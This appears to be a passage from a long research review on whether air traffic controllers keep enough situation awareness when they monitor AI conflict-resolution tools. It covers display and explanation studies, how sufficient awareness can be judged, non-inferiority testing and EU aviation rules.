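The questions also favoured the new displays. For instance, the ordinary display didn't show which turns would resolve a conflict, so people had to work out which aircraft needed the largest turn. Comparing a calculated answer with mental arithmetic shows that the calculation is useful, but not that the circular layout is better than a plain table of the same numbers. Practice may also have contributed, because participants answered the same questions about the same traffic on both displays, and the researchers do not report which display came first.

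The ordinary display did better on some questions. Controllers identified the most urgent conflict faster on it, perhaps because they had used similar displays for years. Familiarity cannot explain the students' results on two questions about whether aircraft were approaching head-on or one was catching up with the other. With the ordinary display, students in the ATL-Viz group answered these questions faster, and those in the RAD-Viz group answered them more accurately. Radar shows that geometry directly, whereas the circular displays require people to reconstruct it. New views should therefore supplement radar rather than replace it.

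### What happened when they resolved conflicts

In the second part of both studies, participants resolved five conflicts by hand in simulated traffic. This part measured performance and workload rather than SA. The controllers did not resolve conflicts significantly faster with the new displays, although the students finished sooner. Neither group reported a significant difference in workload.

Controllers began to deal with the most urgent conflict earlier. With ATL-Viz, the median time to first interaction was 5 to 7 seconds, compared with 18 to 22 seconds on the ordinary display. However, Zohrevandi and colleagues counted moving the mouse over an aircraft as a first interaction, and controllers had to do this on the new displays to enlarge the details. An early movement may have meant that a controller had recognised the conflict, or only that they wanted to read the symbol.

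The result most relevant to monitoring is that 12 of the 38 students tried to move on from the ordinary display without resolving the least urgent conflict. With the new displays, none of the twelve did this, and only one other student tried to leave any conflict unresolved. The researchers interpret the omissions as failures to detect the conflict, but the students may instead have seen it and thought it could wait, which a query would have revealed.

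The layout also affected the order in which students resolved conflicts. More of them worked in order of urgency with ATL-Viz than with the ordinary display, but with RAD-Viz the number who departed from that order rose from one to six out of 18. Some controllers found RAD-Viz unnatural because a long distance from the centre meant little time was left. ATL-Viz and RAD-Viz contained the same information, so checking only that the necessary information was on the screen would not have revealed this difference.

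In both studies, participants worked on their own computers because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers could not watch them. The simulated aircraft flew at constant speed and without wind. Most importantly, no tool was making decisions. The results show that people who have to solve a problem can use these displays to understand it, but a person who only monitors may never open the symbol for B.

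### Better ratings, slower decisions

People do not always perform best with the display they prefer. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared a solution-space diagram with the Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS). Both tools work from the same control problem but draw the limits on safe manoeuvres differently. In a simulation with light and heavy traffic, participants responded faster with HIPS and gave fewer instructions, particularly when traffic was light. Yet they rated the solution-space diagram higher, even though their actions varied more with it.

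Participants also left smaller safety margins with HIPS. Smaller margins can be efficient, because an aircraft that passes 6 NM from another usually makes a smaller detour than one that passes at 9 NM, but they leave less room for error if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. Lyu and colleagues measured performance and preference, not SA, so the faster responses do not show that participants understood the traffic better. They may only have found the solution easier to read off the screen. The result still weakens the case for choosing a display by its ratings, which is largely how TAPAS evaluated its own.

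In their study of controllers, Zohrevandi and colleagues summarise other research on solution-space diagrams, which suggests that showing controllers more has benefits and limits. In one experiment, the diagram reduced controllers' workload, especially in dense traffic. In another, adding information to the diagram increased workload and clutter. In a third, which is closer to monitoring, controllers received automated advice that could be faulty, and the diagram helped them diagnose the faults.

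That experiment tested whether people could find errors in advice they were given to consider. At the automatic level, the controller first has to notice that something needs checking. A trial could test whether controllers notice by having the tool send B up to level 360 for two groups, one with a time-altitude view that includes C and one with radar alone. To separate the display's effect on SA from its effect on performance, the trial would record when each controller first looked at C, whether they predicted the new conflict and what they did about B.

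## What explanations add, and what they leave untested

A time-altitude view can show that sending aircraft B up to level 360 leads to a conflict with C, but it does not show why the tool chose that level. Developers have built explanations that give the tool's reasons, hoping these will also help controllers understand the traffic better. Most researchers who tested these explanations measured whether controllers accepted the tool's advice, trusted it or felt they understood it, which is easier than measuring whether they understood the traffic better.

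### Showing a plan and giving a reason

Transparency means showing what the tool detects, foresees and intends, for example that B will descend to level 340 to avoid A. An explanation gives the reason for choosing that resolution over others, for example that C blocks level 360. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues make a similar distinction and point out that a tool can have either without the other. A developer could reveal every calculation in a neural network without helping controllers understand it. A display could also warn that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes without showing how it predicted this.

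Other researchers use the words differently. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reserves "transparency" for software that a person can inspect and understand directly, such as a decision tree, and uses "explainability" for the pictures or reasons that designers add when the software is too complicated for that. MAHALO and ARTIMATION, two SESAR projects that tested explanations on controllers, both used displays that show which manoeuvres are safe, but MAHALO's researchers described their diagrams as transparency and ARTIMATION's described their pictures as levels of explanation.

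### Four ways to explain a resolution

The tools in both projects resolved conflicts by turning aircraft, so suppose that at four minutes the tool proposes turning B 15° left instead of having it descend. B would then pass behind A, 8.3 NM away at the closest point. The first three rows of the table give explanations for that turn, and the last row gives one for the usual descent.

| Form | What the controller would see | A query it could help answer |
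|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Green over paths that keep B at least 7 NM from A, which need a turn of about 11° left or 27° right; red over the paths in between | Would turning B 20° right keep it 7 NM from A? (No) |
| Diagram of safe manoeuvres | A marked zone of unsafe headings, from 6° left to 21° right, with the proposed heading outside it | Which way does B need the smaller turn? (Left) |
| Diagram with text | The same diagram and "B turns 15° left, passes 8.3 NM from A" | How close will A and B come? (8.3 NM) |
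| Contrast with a rejected resolution | "B descends to 340. Level 360 rejected: conflict with C at 7 min 53 s" | Which aircraft makes level 360 unavailable to B? (C) |

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes the search that produces ARTIMATION's heat map. The tool uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths and scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions they require. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. The heat map overlays the paths the algorithm has tried and blurs them into coloured areas. An area without colour may therefore mean only that the algorithm never tried a path there.

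The project also tested a storyboard, a series of pictures showing each step of the resolution. Some storyboards added a less efficient alternative, or a last-minute resolution in case the controller did not act straight away.

MAHALO's researchers used the solution-space diagram, and in their fullest version added text with the distance at which the aircraft would pass.

Only the contrast mentions C. A controller could study the other three carefully and still not know why B must not climb.

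### Whether the explanation contains the problem

An explanation can improve a controller's picture of the traffic only if it describes the conflict and the controller reads and understands it. The controller must also come to understand the traffic, not just the tool's reasoning.

The conflict tool in the AWARE project comes closest to providing the relevant facts. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues built it for an AI assistant, but the tool itself follows fixed rules (*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, 2026). For each conflict, it records which aircraft should manoeuvre, how long the resolution is valid, whether another controller must agree and whether the aircraft will later need an instruction to return to its route. It also records why it rejected each alternative.

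In a test with modified Swiss traffic, two aircraft were two minutes from their closest point of approach. The tool tried nine manoeuvres and rejected seven. It rejected a 1,000-foot climb for one of them, for example, because a third aircraft was flying at the higher level. A controller who read that reason would know about the third aircraft, which could help if the tool failed.

However, the tool would have nothing to explain if it missed the conflict between A and B. If it had lost C's data, it would record level 360 as free of conflict, and the explanation would repeat the mistake. The list of alternatives is also incomplete, because this version does not evaluate speed changes or turns away from the planned route.

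Explanations can still expose faulty reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, control a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. One controller saw that Hawk was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem, although the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by 1 NM every five minutes. The marking helped the controller see that Hawk was too cautious, but only because the controller could judge the speeds independently.

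Another approach is to explain the traffic instead of the tool's choice. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) describes a machine-learning model, trained on flights around Incheon airport in South Korea, that estimates how strongly each aircraft influences the others. A display of these estimates might draw attention to C before the tool acts, but the researchers mention better situation awareness (SA) only as a possible benefit.

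### Whether controllers would read it

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined working a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. For each of 11 goals, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

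All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, and six for finding out why it treated two similar conflicts differently. When they disagreed with the advice, only half needed an explanation. One controller said they usually didn't need to know the reasons for advice they had rejected. When the advice matched their own judgement, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on demand.

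The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. They ranked ensuring safety near the top, with a median of 1.5, and reports and supervisors near the bottom, at 9.25 and 9.5. The differences between goals were not statistically significant, but demand for explanations was strongest for the tasks that the controllers considered least important to their work. This casts some doubt on whether explanations will keep controllers aware of live traffic.

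Controllers' lack of interest in explanations when they agree with the tool is understandable, but it makes explanations on demand least likely to help when the controller and the tool make the same mistake. Suppose a controller has overlooked C and, like the tool, would send B up to level 360. The controller then has no reason to open an explanation, even one that mentions C.

ARTIMATION's controllers were worried about time. One said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool" (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022, *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*). Some conflicts may allow more time. In the earlier example of B climbing towards C, the controller has 1 minute 43 seconds to notice the problem, which is enough to read a short sentence, but other aircraft also need attention during that time. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation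 Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's summary of MAHALO, warns that advice can add to controllers' tasks because they have to process it and compare it with their own plan.

The AWARE team interviewed nine controllers after trials in Malmö in November 2025. When they would have time to assess the tool's advice, the controllers wanted detailed reasons for it as early as possible, including why the tool recommended a change of level rather than a turn. They also wanted to try out alternatives. They saw fully automatic resolution as more of a safety net for times when a controller lacks the time or awareness to act. Controllers would be least able to use an explanation at those times.

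### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO's experiment offers the most detailed evidence on how controllers respond to more information. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, in which controllers first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine work and proposed a turn for each conflict.

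The researchers varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own style, basing it on the individual's habits, the group's habits, or an optimised model that took no account of controllers' preferences. They also varied how much information they displayed, showing a line for the new heading, the line with a solution-space diagram, or both with text. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, making 18 runs.

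Published counts of the participants range from 34 to 36. Westin and colleagues report 34 but excluded two because of faulty data, so the results come from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 35 without a breakdown. The counts may differ because some people did not complete both phases. Westin and colleagues analysed the two countries separately, so no single test includes more than 18 people.

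An earlier project, MUFASA, gave 16 controllers disguised replays of their own resolutions. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than advice that differed from their own. MAHALO's results were less consistent. The table shows how much controllers in one of the scenarios changed the planned closest distance between aircraft from the tool's proposal.

| Advice based on | Average change in Italy | Average change in Sweden |
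|---|---|---|
| The individual's habits | 1.62 NM | 0.70 NM |
| The group's habits | 1.52 NM | 1.45 NM |
| The optimised model | 0.54 NM | 2.02 NM |

Personal advice therefore needed the smallest changes in Sweden and the largest in Italy. The optimised model's target separation was 6.6 NM in the Italian trial and 10.7 NM in the Swedish one, which may explain much of the difference. The personal advice also only roughly matched each controller's own way of solving conflicts. There were too few data to train a separate machine-learning model for each controller, so the researchers looked for patterns in six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time.

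The amount of information had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures: acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, stated understanding, workload, response time and the change in separation. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more information. Westin and colleagues suggest that the text made it easier for controllers to notice when the tool was aiming for a different separation from the one they preferred.

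A comparison within the Italian group fits this idea. For one conflict, controllers received the optimised advice with the fullest information. The median change was zero for the half whose usual separation was close to the tool's target, and 2.57 NM for the other half. Lower acceptance may therefore mean that controllers read the text and used it to decide. But they learned the tool's target distance, and the researchers did not check whether they also knew more about the surrounding traffic.

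The experiment was unlikely to reveal such a gain. Controllers saw the same two conflicts nine times each, after solving both six times by hand in the first phase. By the later runs, they probably didn't need a diagram to know which aircraft would conflict.

### Heat maps, storyboards and a plain solution

ARTIMATION compared the heat map and storyboard with a "black box" display, which showed the recommended flight paths, the instructions in order and the closest distance between aircraft, but no reasons. The 2024 paper by Hurter and colleagues lists the 21 participants as 10 experts and 11 students in its abstract, but as 11 experts (seven instructors and four former controllers) and 10 students in its description of the participants. The second count is probably right, because Cartocci and colleagues give the same breakdown.

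Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic containing a conflict. They then studied the tool's solution for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the resolution they would choose and filled in questionnaires. They had only one conflict to resolve at a time and no sector to manage, so the experiment could not show whether reading an explanation would distract them from other aircraft.

By their own ratings, participants understood the plain solution better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either alternative. All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it. Trust did not differ significantly between displays. Experts complained that the coloured areas covered information on the radar and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. They also objected to the red, because controllers take it to mean that they must act at once. An explanation that hides aircraft C while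 justifying a turn for aircraft B could easily make the controller's picture worse.

The evidence on SA comes from a single statement, "The tool improved my Situation Awareness of the conflict presented", which participants rated from 1 to 5. In the 2022 paper, nine experts' ratings averaged 3.00 with the plain solution, 3.11 with the heat map and 3.22 with the storyboard. These averages correspond to totals of 27, 28 and 29 points, so the storyboard would have only matched the plain solution if two experts had each rated it one point lower.

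The same paper concludes that "more explanation increases the user situation awareness" but reports no statistical test. The 2024 paper reports that students felt a greater improvement than experts did, but it reports no difference between displays. Pérez-Castán and colleagues still cite it as showing that well-designed explanations can improve SA.

### Lower workload, disputed willingness

Cartocci and colleagues returned to the ARTIMATION experiment and compared only the heat map with the plain solution. They estimated workload from EEG as the ratio of theta strength at the front of the head to alpha strength further back. The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034) for both experts and students. The heat map may have made the solution easier to grasp, or participants may have thought about it less. Participants' drawings might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the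 researchers had no data on how accurate or fast the participants' resolutions were.

They also report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). This contradicts the 2024 paper, which combined the same two questions and found the plain solution significantly more acceptable (p = 0.033). In the 2022 data, nine experts rated the plain solution about one point higher on both questions. If the heat map scored higher overall, the students must have strongly preferred it, and the two groups should have differed. Cartocci and colleagues found no such difference, so the direction of the effect may be wrong in one of the analyses. Until someone resolves this, the result is poor evidence that heat maps make controllers more willing to use a tool.

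| Study | People in the analysis | Evidence on SA | Trust, acceptance, workload and stated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues | 32 controllers | Not measured | No overall effect of more information |
| Hurter and colleagues (2024) | 21 experts and students | One self-rating, no reported difference between displays | Plain solution more acceptable, and clearer than the storyboard |
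| Cartocci and colleagues | The same 21 | Self-rating collected, no result reported | Lower EEG workload with the heat map; willingness disputed |
| Fennedy and colleagues | 8 controllers | Not measured | Stated needs for explanations |
| Pérez-Castán and colleagues | 9 controllers interviewed | Not measured | Conditions for accepting the tool |

None of these studies compared controllers' answers about the traffic with a simulator's record, so they don't show whether explanations improve SA. A good explanation might improve SA even if controllers dislike it.

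### Convincing reasons for a bad decision

Suppose the tool sends B up to level 360 with the explanation "B climbs to pass 1,000 feet above A." This is true and easy to understand. A controller could sincerely agree fully with MAHALO's statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" and still not know that B is now in conflict with C. Controllers' ratings of their own understanding are therefore a particularly poor substitute for measuring SA when an explanation leaves out the decisive fact.

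Advice in a familiar style could increase this risk. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents MAHALO's ideas in a grid of four kinds of AI. "Perfect AI" does "the right thing" and the controller understands why, while "peculiar AI" does something strange for reasons the controller understands. The grid treats advice that matches the controller's style as the right thing to do. None of the four kinds covers a resolution that looks familiar, comes with a clear reason and is wrong.

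Some of ARTIMATION's participants feared that once controllers trusted the tool, they would carry out its suggestions without checking them. Others said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt their solution, and students mentioned this most often. The doubt would be useful if the tool had detected C and the student had not, but harmful in the reverse case.

Explanations may also help controllers catch bad advice. In earlier research summarised by Zohrevandi and colleagues, a solution-space diagram helped controllers diagnose faults in automated advice. CORDIS suggests, as a thought experiment, that greater transparency should reduce agreement with a tool that performs poorly. Controllers in MAHALO changed advice that did not suit them, but mostly to get the distance they preferred, and the researchers did not plant dangerous errors.

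Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by comparing how often controllers overrule good and bad resolutions with and without explanations. If explanations made controllers accept more of both, they would have increased trust without improving judgement. Asking controllers about C before they decide would show whether any improvement came from a better picture of the traffic.

### The case for reliability and training

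Many controllers doubt that explanations belong in live control. The flow planners and controllers in the TAPAS trials cared more about reliable solutions than about explanations, and the ARTIMATION experts mostly wanted a plain solution from a tool they could trust. Hurter and colleagues (2022) recommend using explanations in training to build that trust, then giving controllers the simplest display at work, with more detail on request.

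Simple arithmetic supports them. In the earlier example, the tool missed one conflict in a thousand, or about one in 100 hours of work. If each explanation took five seconds to read, a controller would spend 83 minutes of those 100 hours reading, and the tool would give no explanation for the conflict it missed. The reading would average less than a minute an hour, but most of it would come in busy periods, when there are more conflicts to explain and less time to spare.

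People have time to follow a tool's reasoning during training and debriefing. Kent and colleagues designed a visual history for their agent Mallard, in which a controller or instructor can replay how the agent classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how the plan changed. They intend it for review after a simulation, when stopping to examine C's position puts no aircraft at risk. The controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also considered explanations central to their own training, where instructors could pause the traffic and point to the screen.

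Even so, training cannot replace current information, such as whether the tool has just lost C's data. A more reliable tool would lose data less often, but controllers would also get less practice noticing when it does. A message as short as "340, because C at 360" might preserve the most useful part of an explanation and take little time to read. Researchers could test it by running a full sector with and without the message, and asking controllers about C and about aircraft elsewhere. If controllers knew more about C with the message but less about the rest of the traffic, the message would have narrowed their attention.

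## When awareness counts as sufficient

Suppose controllers monitoring a resolution tool answer 78% of the queries in a trial correctly. To judge whether that is enough, researchers need a sufficiency criterion, a rule they fix before the trial so that they cannot fit it to the result. They could accept the controllers' word that they know enough, require a minimum score, require that awareness be not materially worse than under present working methods, or require that controllers recover safely when the tool fails. There is a good case for each rule, but a controller who would not intervene in time can still pass under any of them.

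### Four possible criteria

Controllers know the job better than researchers do, and they may notice that they lack information no query covers. If experienced controllers say they cannot follow what a tool is doing, a high query score is a poor reason to overrule them. Their approval, such as the TAPAS controllers' judgement that they had enough information, is weaker evidence than their objections, because a controller who has never noticed aircraft C would also say they had enough information.

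A minimum score is the same for everyone and does not depend on confidence. It is also the only option for knowledge that has no counterpart in today's work, such as whether the tool has told B to descend. But the minimum is hard to choose. In the earlier study that Endsley and Rodgers used for comparison, trainees who were controlling traffic themselves got 73% of altitudes right, so their average would have fallen below a minimum of 80%.

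A controller like the hypothetical Kim, who knew the other traffic but not what the tool was doing, can also pass on total score. The few facts a controller needs to intervene should therefore have their own requirement. Luck affects who passes too. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, someone with a 70% chance of answering each query correctly would pass 24% of the time, while someone with an 85% chance would fail 17% of the time.

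Researchers can compare controllers' awareness with the tool to their awareness under present working methods, without knowing how much awareness is enough in absolute terms. If today's service is acceptably safe and controllers know as much with the tool as without it, the tool has not taken away knowledge they relied on. But an average can hide one controller's loss. If seven controllers each score 5 points higher with the tool and an eighth scores 35 points lower, the average change is zero. Losses can also accumulate. If three successive tools each lower scores by 9 points and researchers compare each tool only with the one before it, all three could meet a 10-point limit even though controllers end up 27 points below where they began.

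Testing whether controllers can recover from a failure comes closest to testing their actual duty, and it requires no theory of what they should be aware of. However, a skilled controller who has ignored the traffic can still pass if an alarm alerts them to the failure. Supporting a 95% recovery rate also takes 59 successes in 59 trials.

Because these criteria have different weaknesses, a trial can combine them. Researchers could require controllers to recover from silent failures, correctly answer questions about the conflicts involved, and show no material loss of awareness of the other traffic. They could also stop if controllers object, without counting approval as a reason to proceed.

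### How European validations judge awareness

European research projects must formally decide whether controllers' awareness is sufficient before a tool moves to the next stage of development. Human-factors specialists list claims about the people who will use the tool, gather evidence, and mark each related issue or expected benefit as open or closed. They close an item when the evidence resolves it sufficiently or when they foresee no need for further work.

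SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) applies this process to tools that use flight data transmitted by aircraft to detect conflicts and help controllers resolve them. The criterion for individual awareness is "Human actors can maintain a sufficient level of situation awareness." The main text gives no number for "sufficient", and the success criteria are in a separate log. The descriptions of three of the exercises include how awareness was measured.

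| Exercise | Measure of awareness | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, nine controllers | EUROCONTROL's SASHA questionnaire and the China Lake self-rating scale | Awareness "was improved" |
| Switzerland | A questionnaire written for the exercise | Controllers kept "an acceptable situational awareness level" |
| Poland | The SASHA questionnaire | Controllers reported that awareness had decreased |

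The specialists closed the item on individual awareness, citing the Bulgarian and Swiss results. They put the Polish result under shared awareness within the team, an item they left open. They suggest that a new system and an unstable platform may partly explain the Polish result, which is plausible, but unfamiliar equipment can also distort favourable ratings. The Polish controllers also found the traffic too heavy to work efficiently while examining the new aircraft data, which may itself be a sign that the display did not help them stay aware of the traffic situation.

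The assessment plan had recommended questionnaires and "situational awareness probes", meaning queries. The descriptions of the exercises list questionnaires, debriefings, observations and data recordings, but no queries. The criterion was therefore judged largely from controllers' own reports, although it sounds like a minimum standard. The Bulgarian exercise included baseline runs without the new tool, but its researchers compared ratings rather than what controllers knew.

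There was less evidence on tool failure. An earlier assessment of seven exercises with related tools, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (2019), also relied on questionnaires and debriefings to assess whether a conflict tool improved awareness. It recommended that later trials include "tool failure" scenarios so that researchers could study how controllers return to manual work. It also noted that controllers need more exposure to the tools before they trust them enough to become complacent.

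The 2023 assessment built partly on that work, but it states that the transition between automatic and manual modes "was not directly addressed in scenarios". In some runs the tools lost the data transmitted by aircraft, warned the controllers and reverted to their older prediction method. The controllers coped, but the failure was only partial and they had been warned of it. Observers in Bulgaria also saw controllers scanning for conflicts themselves and considering their own resolutions. This is encouraging for a tool that gives advice, but it is weak evidence of what controllers would do if the tool acted by itself.

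One item on the final checklist is whether users tested the tools under realistic conditions, "including abnormal and degraded conditions". It is marked "Yes", with a note that the Swiss exercise only partly covered degraded conditions. This gap matters less here because the checklist governs progress through a research programme, not entry into service, and because the controllers in these exercises still made the decisions. For a tool that controllers only monitor, the most important question is whether they are aware enough to handle degraded conditions, and the same kind of evidence would not answer it.

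### One controller in place of two

A trial at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used the comparison with present methods more explicitly. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, tested whether one controller with six support tools could do the work of the usual pair. They compared the new arrangement with one they considered safe. They said the alternative, a fixed safety threshold, would require an analytical model and involve a great deal of uncertainty.

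In autumn 2023, seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked a simulated upper-airspace sector at 40% and 80% of its declared capacity, the maximum number of aircraft it may handle in a given period. The tools highlighted conflicts due within five minutes, accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict, and proposed a new flight path when the controller asked for one.

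Hunger and colleagues decided against queries as intrusive and insensitive. The first objection is fair, but Endsley's meta-analysis contradicts the second, at least for SAGAT. Hunger and colleagues instead inferred awareness from how often aircraft left the sector at a different level from the level agreed with the next sector. This measure is objective and does not interrupt the controller. In the example, it would catch a controller who let B leave at level 340 without telling a neighbour who expected it at 350.

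| Traffic | Who worked the sector | Runs counted | Exit-level errors per run | Errors of more than 1,000 feet per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of capacity | Two controllers | 3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 40% of capacity | One controller with tools | 5 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 80% of capacity | Two controllers | 7 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% of capacity | One controller with tools | 7 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

With no controller, the same traffic produced 16 errors at the lower level and 27 at the higher one. The error rates are higher than they would be in real operations because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately did not correct mistakes.

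Hunger and colleagues conclude that situation awareness is "hardly impaired", partly because they found no significant differences. They also acknowledge that there were too few errors for the usual statistical tests, so the lack of a significant difference is almost no evidence that awareness was unimpaired. The averages imply about 13 errors by pairs and 29 by single controllers in light traffic. If those errors were independent, a rough 95% interval for the effect of working alone would run from 30% fewer errors to about 2.6 times as many in light traffic, and from 34% fewer to 30% more in heavy traffic. Errors by the same controller are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

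The separation results look much better. Aircraft breached the separation minima seven times in 11 runs with two controllers, who had no tool to point out conflicts, and never in 14 runs with one controller, who had such a tool. This is good evidence that the controller and the tools together kept aircraft apart, but weak evidence that the controller would have found the conflicts alone. Hunger and colleagues suggest that one reason for the higher error rate in light traffic is that the tools did not highlight exit levels as they did conflicts. If they are right, the controllers did better where the tools directed their attention.

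The comparison also changed several things at once. In the single-controller runs, every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link, which cut the share of time the controller spent talking on the radio from 22% to 2% in heavy traffic. To isolate the effect of the tools on awareness, researchers would have to give the pairs data link too.

Hunger and colleagues present the trial as a proof of concept that needs confirmation, and it was useful as one. Later research has not necessarily measured awareness more directly. For example, a June 2025 trial of AI support tools at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, included single-controller operations and assessed awareness, workload and trust through structured questionnaires (ENAC, 2025).

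### Testing whether awareness is no worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that two conditions are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small or noisy trial rarely do, so if "no significant difference" counts as a pass, testing fewer people makes it easier to pass. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that awareness is materially worse with the AI tool, and the tool passes only if the data rule that out.

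The researchers proceed as follows:

1. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. Here it is 10 percentage points on a set of queries.
2. Each controller works similar traffic with and without the tool, and the researchers subtract the score without it from the score with it.
3. From the average difference d, the standard deviation s of the differences and the number of controllers n, they calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound, d − t × s/√n. The value of t comes from a standard table and depends on n.
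4. They conclude that awareness is not materially worse only if this bound is above −10.

For eight controllers whose differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√8, or 5.30, and t is 1.895. If the average score is the same with and without the tool, the lower bound is 0 − 1.895 × 5.30 = −10.05. The trial fails because the data are still compatible with a loss slightly larger than the margin.

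The next table compares the two tests, with the same standard deviation throughout.

| Controllers | Average change | Ordinary two-sided test | Lower bound | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 points | No significant difference | −10.05 | Fails |
| 8 | −12 points | No significant difference | −22.0 | Fails |
| 16 | 0 points | No significant difference | −6.6 | Passes |
| 100 | −4 points | Significantly worse | −6.5 | Passes |

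The second row is the dangerous case because an ordinary test finds no significant difference, even though controllers lost an average of 12 points, which is more than the margin the researchers had said they would accept. In the last row the loss is real, but the trial was large enough to show that it is smaller than the margin.

To find out how many controllers a trial needs, researchers also have to choose its power, the probability that it passes if the tool truly does no harm. For 80% power, the normal approximation gives

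n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 13.9

or about 14 controllers. The exact calculation, which allows for having to estimate the standard deviation, gives about 16. With eight, a harmless tool would pass only about half the time. If the tool truly cost controllers 3 points, which the margin allows, the approximation would require 29 controllers, because only 7 points of the margin would be left.

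### What JARVIS could have shown

The design of the JARVIS trial, with eight experienced controllers and two kinds of resolution advice, suits such a comparison. According to ENAC (2025), the first real-time validation session ran from 24 to 28 March 2025, after a dry run earlier that month. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* identifies the baseline as conflict detection by TESLA, an Airbus tool also used in the Bulgarian exercise. The trial could not show what happens when a tool acts by itself, because controllers still separated the traffic in all three conditions.

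Eight controllers are also a small sample for comparing three conditions. If the differences in their query scores had the 15-point spread in the example, even identical averages would not rule out a drop in awareness of 10 points or more. A smaller problem is that eight controllers cannot be divided equally among the six possible orders of the conditions, so practice could slightly favour one condition.

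SESAR Joint Undertaking's *JARVIS* gives the project's end date as 31 May 2026, but by early December 2026 SESAR appears not to have published any results on awareness from the trial. The trial therefore offers a promising design but no evidence yet for or against either kind of advice.

### Making the comparison fair

Researchers who cannot recruit more controllers can sometimes reduce the spread by asking more queries. Suppose each controller answers 20 queries in each condition and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would then give the differences a standard deviation of 12.6 points, which accounts for most of the 15-point spread. With 40 queries in each condition, the total spread would fall to about 12 points, and the study would need nine controllers instead of 14 under the normal approximation. However, more queries would interrupt the controllers more often, which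 could alter the awareness the researchers are trying to measure.

The margin needs to be justified. On a 20-query test, a 10-point drop means two more wrong answers. Forgetting two call signs may not matter, but not knowing that aircraft A and B are converging and that B has not started to descend could be disastrous. One way to justify a margin is to introduce failures deliberately in an earlier study and measure how far scores can fall before controllers begin to recover too late.

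A harmful tool can also pass a non-inferiority test if the queries are too easy. When everyone scores 95% in every condition, the differences are small and the lower bound is well above the margin, even if the tool has reduced controllers' awareness. Researchers can check for this by adding a short condition that should reduce awareness, such as hiding part of the traffic for a few minutes. If scores do not fall in that condition, equal scores with and without the tool do not show that the tool preserves awareness.

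The test can also miss a large loss in one controller. The group in which seven controllers gained 5 points and one lost 35 has an average change of zero, a standard deviation of 14.1 and a lower bound of −9.5, so it passes. The researchers would have to examine the eighth controller separately to find out whether the fall came from bad luck with the queries or from the tool disrupting that controller's way of working.

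### What regulators require

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already requires air traffic service providers to compare a changed system with the old one. They must use safety criteria that, if met, predict that the system will be as safe after the change as before it, unless they can justify an exception. The comparison covers the safety of the whole system, including its human elements, but does not set a minimum level of situation awareness for the controller.

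The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds requirements for human oversight, but they would apply to air traffic management providers mainly through aviation law. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 108 instructs the European Commission to take this and the other requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules for air traffic management.

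The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to prepare those rules. According to EASA, its proposal NPA 2025-07 responds to the Act's high-risk requirements with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to support AI in the fields identified in Article 108. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal's publication to 10 November 2025. It was then a non-binding draft open for comment.

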